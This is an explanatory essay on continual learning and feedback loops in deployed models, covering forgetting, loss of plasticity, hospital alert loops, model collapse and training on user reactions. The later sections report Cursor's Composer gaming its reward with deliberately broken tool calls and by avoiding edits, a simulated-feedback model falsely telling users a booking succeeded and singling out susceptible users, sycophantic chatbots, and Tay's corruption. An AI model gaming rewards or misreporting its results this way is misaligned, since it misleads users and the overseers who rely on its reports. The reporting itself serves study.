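In *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*, Chee, Oveissi and colleagues (2023) tested an adaptive autopilot on a four-rotor drone. It followed a test path more closely than a fixed autopilot did, but its gains kept drifting and the drone's pitch began to oscillate rapidly. The team then added a dead zone, which stops small errors from changing the gains. This curbed the drift and the oscillations in both simulation and flight, and the drone followed the path about as well as before.

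The dead zone has to be wider than the noise, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) bases the zone's width on the largest disturbance the engineer expects. A bank would have to apply a dead zone to errors averaged over many payments, because each label is either 0 or 1 and even a good model's prediction rarely matches it exactly.

Engineers can also put a hard limit on the size of the parameters. This prevented drift in the experiments reported in *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017), but there was no well-defined procedure for choosing the limit. One suggestion was to first run the system without a limit and see how far the parameters moved, but this is hard to recommend for a system already serving customers.

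Neither remedy would have helped the two-weight model. Its error of 1 was real, so a dead zone sized for noise would have allowed the update, and any sensible limit would have allowed values of 2.5 and 0.5. A third remedy from control engineering would have worked: persistent excitation, which means using commands varied enough to determine all the parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe controllers that rely on it.

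### Protecting old knowledge

The machine-learning equivalent is replay, in which a program mixes stored old cases with the new ones. If it alternates between the two cases above, the model settles on (2, 1), the only weights that fit both. Replay is probably the first thing to try, but it needs the old data, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out may be unavailable. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that the stock of cases to rehearse keeps growing, and that the results of a language model's many rounds of training all need protecting. Old cases can also be out of date. If a bank replayed payments from before criminals learned to trick customers out of their passcodes, it would teach its model that a correct passcode still means a safe payment.

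Another approach penalises changes to important parameters. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, adds a term to the error that the model minimises:

λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, the old case used only the first weight, so F is (1, 0) and training leads to (2, 1) without any old data. This result depends heavily on the importance estimates. If the penalty treated both weights alike, with λ = 2, the model would settle at (2.25, 0.25) and get both cases wrong. The method must also store an old value and an importance estimate for each parameter, which adds 14 billion numbers for a model with seven billion parameters.

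Developers can instead freeze the original model and train only a small added part. The most popular method for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it might train two thin grids totaling 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original, and add their product to the frozen weights. This addition has little room for new knowledge. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which cannot turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. While the addition is attached, it affects answers to old questions as well as new ones, but removing it restores the old model exactly.

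The last option is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and store new facts outside the model. For each request, a program searches stored documents and gives the model the relevant ones, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't overwrite the model's knowledge, but its answers depend on what the search finds. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes the memory system of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for often bringing up irrelevant details, such as a user's job hunt in reply to a question about fruit flies.

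### Networks that stop learning

Long training on changing tasks can also leave a network unable to learn new things well, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, which hurts a model's performance on old cases, this problem hurts performance on current ones, even with plenty of correct labels.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet photographs in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They built 2,000 tasks, each requiring a small network to tell two kinds of object apart. The network trained on 1,200 labelled images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The next task used a different pair of objects. Between tasks, the program reset the parameters feeding the output layer and kept the rest. The score covered only the current task,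 so forgetting earlier ones could not lower it.

The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The largest of the three main step sizes gave the highest accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy eventually fell below the linear model's. With smaller steps, accuracy rose before it declined, so a developer who stopped testing after a few tasks might have concluded that the network was getting better at learning. One member of the team independently reproduced the result to rule out a programming error.

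Ordinary training gives a network small random weights only once, at the start. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying this randomness. After every example, it gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units, the simple functions that make up each layer. This appeared to preserve the ability to learn indefinitely. Simpler measures also helped, such as steadily shrinking all the weights and adding small random changes. Two standard techniques, the Adam training algorithm and dropout, made the problem worse.

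Resetting units could conflict with preserving old knowledge, since a unit that looks useless in July might hold what the model learned about December. Researchers still disagree about what causes the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on several candidates, including neurons that fall dormant and changes in the curvature of the error surface. These could be parts of the same process.

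A bank that trains a new model from scratch every month avoids the problem, because the new model doesn't inherit weights from earlier training. Starting from last month's parameters may be cheaper, but it can make the new model less accurate. Dohare and colleagues cite an experiment by Ash and Adams in which a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it was much less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start.

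### Recent experiments with language models

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters produces its own training material using a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, and a program trains a LoRA adapter on that list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its score is the reward for reinforcement learning, so over time the model learns to write lists that are more useful for training. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

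| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on a passage alone achieved almost nothing, so feeding a chatbot the day's news would be a poor way to update it. SEAL also has no protection against forgetting, and the model's scores on earlier passages gradually declined as SEAL updated it on new ones. Each trial of a list took 30 to 45 seconds because SEAL had to train and test a separate version of the model. Each training passage also needed questions with known answers.

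*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates normal use with offline phases. In an offline phase, a program activates spare parameters and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts of the model have learned, which protects the older parameters. The model then generates practice material for itself. In a similar test on single passages, this method scored 48.9%, against 46.7% for SEAL. Without the practice material, it scored only 35.7%. The researchers also had models learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The version with the most offline stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged performance on at least one of them. A drawback of the method is that the model needs more active parameters as it learns.

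Lin and colleagues tried to confine each update to a tiny part of the model. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. The model uses only 128 of them for each word or word fragment. To teach the model a fact, a program trains only the 500 slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. The program ranks each slot by its share of use on the new fact times log(1,001/(n + 1)), where n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use that slot. A slot used in every batch scores zero, so the program doesn't train it.

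The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11% with sparse updates, 71% with LoRA and 89% with training all the parameters. Part of the advantage came from a different training algorithm, but sparse updates also caused less forgetting when every method used the same one. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added sparse memories to existing pretrained models and again found little forgetting. Full fine-tuning learned less and severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

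Another method uses one model as both teacher and student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher each question and an expert's answer, but give the student only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Learning from its own answers keeps the student closer to the original model than copying the expert's answers would.

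The team tested self-distillation on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen. The model then answered 89% of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after further training on the article text. A frozen model that received the right article with each question scored 91%. For facts like these, an outside memory with a perfect search is still slightly better, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. Self-distillation is more attractive for skills, which are harder to look up. One model learned three skills in turn while keeping the earlier ones.

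Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It scored seven points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter model but did worse on a three-billion-parameter one, which was too weak to be a good teacher. Some forgetting remained, and the student sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

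In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues went further with a model that edits its own parameters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a test in which the model repaired a deliberately broken version of itself, and larger models did better. Repairing a known fault is easier to score than learning from everyday use, where nobody has identified the faults.

These experiments show that Premise 3 can come close to holding for three skills or a thousand facts. A deployed model might take in that many facts in an hour and run for years. Some image models collapsed only in longer tests, so a model that does well in these experiments could still fail in deployment.

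### The debate over learning after release

Little of this work has visibly reached the chatbots people use. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as largely static once deployed. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, current agents learn continually only through text files that software gives to the model. The coding tool Cursor is a partial exception. No leading laboratory appears to have announced a general chatbot whose parameters change as people use it.

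Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" because developers have outsourced learning to human experts, who choose the data, design the rewards and decide the order of training. A larger training set cannot make up for this, they argue, because the real world keeps changing and always contains cases the set lacks. They propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. This is a plan for research, so it doesn't show that such a system would avoid forgetting.

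In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that developers would not solve it within a few years. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast months later.

Patel gives fuller reasons for wanting models to learn from use in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Developers can train a coding model on thousands of copies of the same task, but they can't rerun an election or a court case. Some of the most useful information appears only when people use a model at work. Between 30% and 50% of a laboratory's computing goes on serving users, which currently does little to improve the model. These are good reasons, but the examples also show why learning from use is difficult, because a model that learns from the verdict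 in a two-year court case has to wait two years for it.

The main counter-argument is that a model could learn a job without changing its parameters if it could take in six months of experience as text. Patel doubts that this text can keep growing, and thinks that compressing experience into parameters helps a model generalise. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even without continual learning.

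Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. He gave no date for a solution, but the results from sparse memory and self-distillation offer some support for his view. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, no widely used chatbot has such a solution, though laboratories may have unreleased models that do better. It is too early to judge Patel's forecast, and whether it proves right will depend on what counts as a solution. Lambert might accept a frozen model with a long enough memory, but Patel wants the parameters to change.

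## When a system's decisions change the data it learns from

Suppose a hospital model estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and sends staff an alert if the risk is 30% or more. In a group of 100 similar patients, 40 would deteriorate without early treatment. The model correctly puts their risk at 40%, staff treat them early, and only 20 deteriorate.

The hospital then retrains the model on its latest records. Because 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, the new model puts the risk at 20%, and the alerts stop. Staff no longer treat such patients early, so 40 of the next 100 deteriorate. The next retraining raises the estimate to 40%, and the alerts resume. Over many rounds, an average of 30 patients in 100 deteriorate, compared with 20 if the hospital had never retrained the model.

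This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that it or its successor later learns from. It violates Premise 4, that the system's own actions do not produce the signals it learns from. The labels were still correct and prompt, and the model lost no old knowledge.

The loop arises whether a person or a program starts the retraining, but a program speeds it up. If an analyst retrains the model every January, the alerts last a year, and the analyst has time to ask doctors why the risk halved. A program that retrains the model weekly would stop the alerts after seven days. An automatic release gate would probably approve the change, because the new estimate of 20% matches the latest records, while the old one looks twice as high as it should be.

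Incremental updates make the loop harder to see. If the model keeps a running estimate of the group's risk with a step size of 0.01, the estimate falls from 40% to 30% after about 69 patients. It then stays near 30%, because treated patients' outcomes lower it and untreated patients' outcomes raise it. About half the patients get an alert and 30 in 100 deteriorate, which matches the model's prediction, so a monitor that compares predicted with actual risk would detect no problem.

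### Predictions that prevent or cause the outcome

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the success of models like this one makes them look less accurate. One example is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. The more often this treatment prevents the predicted low blood pressure, the less accurate the model appears.

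A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In another of their examples, a hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%.

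This loop is more dangerous because it doesn't correct itself. When the hospital's alerts stop, the outcomes of untreated patients at least show the true risk. But a hospital that never gives ECMO to transplant patients can't learn from its own records that the treatment has improved.

These examples are hypothetical, and real records are harder to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of data, readmissions may have been falling relative to the model's predictions. If so, either the hospital had become better at preventing them or the model had become less accurate, and the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions isn't enough to tell which. Updating the model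 as if it had become less accurate could remove a useful warning.

### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai simulated feedback loops using 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care.

In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted deaths and then retrained it. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If specificity started at 80%, a loss of that size would raise the number of false alarms among 100 survivors from 20 to between 27 and 51.

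Treatment weakens the link between warning signs and outcomes in a hospital's records, so a model retrained on them can produce too few alerts or too many. The model may stop issuing alerts if the alert threshold stays fixed. If the hospital lowers the threshold to keep catching most of the deaths, the model will probably flag many more patients who were never in danger.

In the second scenario, the hospital used a kidney-injury model and later trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a model that helps prevent one condition also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so it changes the data on both the condition and deaths.

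In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Freezing a model therefore doesn't protect it from the effects of other models in the same hospital. The losses depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond and how well treatment works, so they are not forecasts for any particular hospital.

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals promptly start recording which patients a prediction has affected, and that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital where they plan to use a model. Keeping the record is probably more important, because without it nobody can later distinguish patients who did well because of an alert from those who were never at risk.

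### Estimating what would have happened without the alerts

A hospital with good records can estimate how accurate its model would look if nobody had acted on it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derived formulas for this. The corrected precision is

P(D | A) − CE/P(A)

Here P(D | A) is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, P(A) is the share of all patients the model flags, and CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 20 of them deteriorate despite treatment, and the alerts prevent another 20 cases. Then CE is −0.02, and the corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. If 10 unflagged patients also deteriorate, recall appears to be 20 out of 30, or 67%, but it would have been 40 out of 50, or 80%, without the treatment.

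Nobody can observe CE directly, but the hospital can estimate it by multiplying the increase in the share of patients treated since the alerts began by the change in risk that treatment causes. In the example, the alerts raise the share of patients who get early treatment by 10 percentage points, and treatment lowers each treated patient's risk by 20 points, so the estimate is 0.10 × (−0.20) = −0.02.

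In the team's simulations, the model never changed, but when alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its recall appeared about 40% too low and its precision about 65% too low. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

The correction is only as good as the estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who may do worse than untreated patients even if the treatment works. The hospital has to adjust for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and it can't test whether it has missed something. Simply adding treatment as an input to the model can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to associate treatment with high risk. The method also assumes that each patient gets a single prediction of a yes-or-no outcome, and that doctors respond only to alerts.

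Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients would avoid most of these assumptions. If the hospital retrained its model only on those patients, the estimate would stay at 40% and the loop would end. But with 100 withheld alerts, the 95% range around that estimate would still be about 30% to 50%, and 20 more patients would deteriorate than if staff had received the alerts. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on them as part of standard care.

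A trial is easier to justify before a hospital adopts the model, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use the model or not. But such trials can take years, and the model may need retraining by the end. The team also suggests models that predict each patient's outcome under different treatments. Such a model could predict a 40% risk without early treatment and 20% with it, so a treated patient's recovery would no longer count as evidence that the patient had been safe. Ideally, though, this kind of model also needs data from randomised trials.

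The bank's version of the problem is easier to solve because the solution would cost the bank a little money but wouldn't cause anyone to miss a medical treatment. The bank could approve a random one in a hundred of the small payments it would otherwise block, then refund customers for any that turned out to be fraudulent.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Some feedback loops settle down without any such measures. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this happens. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on a case z. Each retraining chooses

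θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. The team proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. The smoothness β is an upper bound on how fast the error's gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

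For example, a lender charges customers more interest if it predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose a customer's true risk is 5% plus half the predicted risk. A prediction of 5% leads to a true risk of 7.5%, and a retrained prediction of 7.5% leads to 8.75%. With repeated retraining, the predicted and true risks both approach 10%. Here ε is 0.5, and γ equals β if the lender measures squared error, so the condition holds and each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 10%.

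At 10%, the model's predictions match the records, although the lender's charges cause half of the defaults. A model that predicted no risk would be too optimistic but more accurate than this stable model. Only 5% of its customers would default, so its average squared error would be 0.05 instead of 0.09. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and most accurate models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model. But low error is not always a good aim, because the ECMO model that predicts 0% survival would make no errors if every patient it excluded died.

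*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) finds a more useful stable point. Under its assumptions, a model that predicts what would happen without alerts can stay the same through retraining, even though it overstates the risk for patients who then get treated. In the hospital, that model would keep predicting 40% and the alerts would continue.

Ordinary retraining has no stable point in the hospital example, because a tiny drop in the estimate from 30% to just below it doubles the number of patients who deteriorate. Any prediction of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20%, and any lower prediction leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the answers alternate between 1 and 0 forever. They also studied updating a model one small step at a time. Their proof for very small steps requires a weaker response, ε < γ/(β + γ), but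 they did not determine whether such updates are really less stable or the proof is just less precise.

Later work has extended the theory to stronger responses. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that once the response is even slightly too strong for the original condition, finding a stable model can be as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient general solution. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this difficulty by retraining on all past data instead of only the latest, then picking at random among the resulting models. For suitable measures of error, this mixture becomes stable however the data respond, even if they jump at a threshold. Such a jump occurs in Wisconsin schools, where students' chances of graduating change abruptly at the cutoff below which they get extra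 help.

In the hospital, however, the mixture produces the same result as the incremental updates. The estimates settle near 30%, about half of the models send alerts, and 30 patients in 100 deteriorate. On average, no fixed prediction would fit the resulting records better, but no fewer patients deteriorate than when the alerts alternated.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about recommenders. In this model, the time people spend watching a video is *a* times its quality plus *b* times its predicted watch time, since the platform promotes videos it expects to do well. A penalty δ on large predictions divides the new predictions by 1 + δ at each retraining. If *b* = 2, errors double at each retraining without the penalty. With δ = 2, they shrink by a third each time, and the predictions eventually rank the videos by quality.

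The predictions rank the videos correctly but don't necessarily give the true watch times. That may be enough for a recommender, but a hospital that uses a 30% risk threshold needs the actual risk. If the model's influence varies between videos, even the ranking can be wrong. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. This is false for a song the recommender has stopped playing or a payment the bank always blocks.

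### Training on a model's own outputs

A language model's outputs can become training data too, because people publish them on the web and developers collect web text to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studied what happens when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. It found that the models first lose rare cases and can eventually produce text with little resemblance to the original data. This is called model collapse, and it is defined by decline across generations rather than by comparison with one unchanged model.

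Rare cases disappear partly by chance. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain word, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without the word will never produce it, so a model trained on its output can't learn it. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute errors to imperfect training methods and to models too simple to represent the data.

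Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters, starting with Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

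Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy more broadly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models on children's stories, then either replaced the stories with each new model's output or added the output to everything already collected. Error rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed the same or fell when it accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the decline came from repeated copying without the original data, not from machine-written text alone.

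For linear models, accumulation provably keeps the error within a fixed limit. Under replacement, every generation adds one unit of error, so 100 generations add 100 units. Under accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i² units, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 units. Growing the dataset without keeping the original data isn't enough, because generation i then adds 1/i units and the total keeps rising, though slowly. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

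By 2026, researchers broadly agreed about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, but reports that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. The share needed depends partly on how collapse is defined. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead tests whether a model does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could fail both tests without getting worse from one generation to the next.

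*Position* (2025) calculates that in a simple model, the number of generations before the data collapse to a single outcome grows in proportion to the size of each dataset. With a million samples and 1,000 equally common outcomes, this would take on the order of seven million generations. Total collapse is therefore a remote threat, but rare outcomes can vanish much sooner.

Even when developers keep the original text, they shouldn't necessarily keep all the generated text. Hardt shows that if each generation trains on 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks to a tenth in 22 generations. If developers add text in the same proportions but never discard any, this takes roughly ten billion generations. These calculations assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the chance loss of rare words. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026)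 account for sample size in *From Collapse to Improvement* and find that fresh human data can still prevent collapse even if its share shrinks over time, provided the samples are large enough.

A developer who trains a new model on web text every year would have five years to notice a decline over five generations. A chatbot that trained on its own replies every day would go through five generations in five days. But its developer could log which words the model wrote and leave them out of training, much as a hospital can record which patients had an alert. Developers who collect web text have no such log for most of it.

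## When users and attackers shape what a system learns

The coding tool Cursor trains its model on the reactions of the programmers who use it and can release a new version about every five hours. This arrangement depends on Premise 5 in the case for automatic adaptation, that the signals reflect what the operators want and nobody can game them. The premise can fail even when nobody means harm, because the model can learn to score well in ways the operators never intended. It can also fail because users reward answers that are bad for them, or because attackers feed the system false data.

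### Training a coding model on live use

Cursor first tried live training on Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the method with a simplified reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing one only when p is above 25%.

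Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't accept.

Cursor's larger model, Composer, writes and edits code on request. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person directing the work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor added training on real use. The editor records how people respond to the current version. Other software turns billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from these interactions into reward signals and adjusts all of the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor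 then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

The short cycle helps training as well as users, because people react to a particular version of the system. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on reactions to an older version makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. These reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

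In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest but useful, although Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two figures have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, because they are based on the kind of user reaction that Cursor trains on.

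Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that still learns from real interactions and gets a new version several times a day. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer often needs to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

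Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. An attempt with a chance s of success earns 2s − 1 on average, while a broken call earns 0, so breaking the call scores better whenever s is below 50%. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then earns −1, and even an attempt with a 10% chance of success does better, at −0.8. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the staff noticed this fault.

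The second, subtler fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were probably useful, since programmers' requests can be ambiguous. But nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of replies containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Staff saw the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

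Tab's reward was intentionally set to zero for doing nothing, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. Composer's reward had a similar feature by accident, and the model learned to avoid difficult work as a result.

### Whether users catch the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit any fault in how a company collects and scores its data. But they argue that it is also less likely to go unnoticed. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real programmers want working code and react badly when they don't get it, so each attempt at cheating in effect alerts the company to a fault it needs to fix.

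Cursor's examples give this argument little support. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but that couldn't affect the training while Cursor was discarding those examples. A single clarifying question looks reasonable to the user who receives it, and the problem only became visible in data from many conversations. People had to find both faults and rewrite the scoring. At one release every five hours, a fault that staff notice after a week has already been in about 33 versions.

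Developers can also detect cheating in simulated training. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained this model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, which led to more reward hacking. Cursor used monitoring tools to find and diagnose the problems, without waiting for users to complain.

The argument is strongest when users can quickly see a failure, such as a program that won't run, and much weaker when they enjoy the fault. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users leave on about one reply in a thousand. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each from real users. The helpfulness scores below come from a separate model trained on experts' preferences.

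| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user hadn't finished. It also received the most hearts, so a company that chose among the three versions by hearts alone would have released the least helpful one.

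Hearts had looked like a sensible signal. Among new users, a first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But such a correlation can break down once a model trains on the signal, because the model can get hearts without doing whatever made people stay.

Learning from users can sometimes harm other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that they rated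 its answers 9% higher in quality. A system that learned from those ratings would become more flattering, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and the other person in the conflict would have no say in what it learned.

Users also can't give a low rating for a failure they don't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else, so a test on typical users would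 have missed the problem. Because a language model played the users, these experiments are evidence of what such training can produce, but not of how often it happens in practice.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, though the case is less clear than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, promising that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay would also record conversations to tailor its replies to each person, according to Fortune (2016). According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a post on the message board 4chan a few hours later encouraged people to bombard Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon posting such language itself. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

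Many of Tay's worst posts involved no learning. Tay had a function that repeated whatever followed the words "repeat after me", so a chatbot that never updated would have posted the same things if it had the same function. IFLScience attributed the episode to this function and the lack of any filter for bigotry. Fortune also reported that Microsoft had apparently set up no automatic filter for racist terms.

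Other offensive replies came unprompted. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes an ordinary conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's answer linked him to Hitler. The later account in the database attributes this reply to what Tay had learned from the trolls. That is plausible, but the reply could also have come from the public data Microsoft used to train Tay before its release. Asking a saved copy from launch day the same question would have helped to identify the source.

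### How false data moves a model

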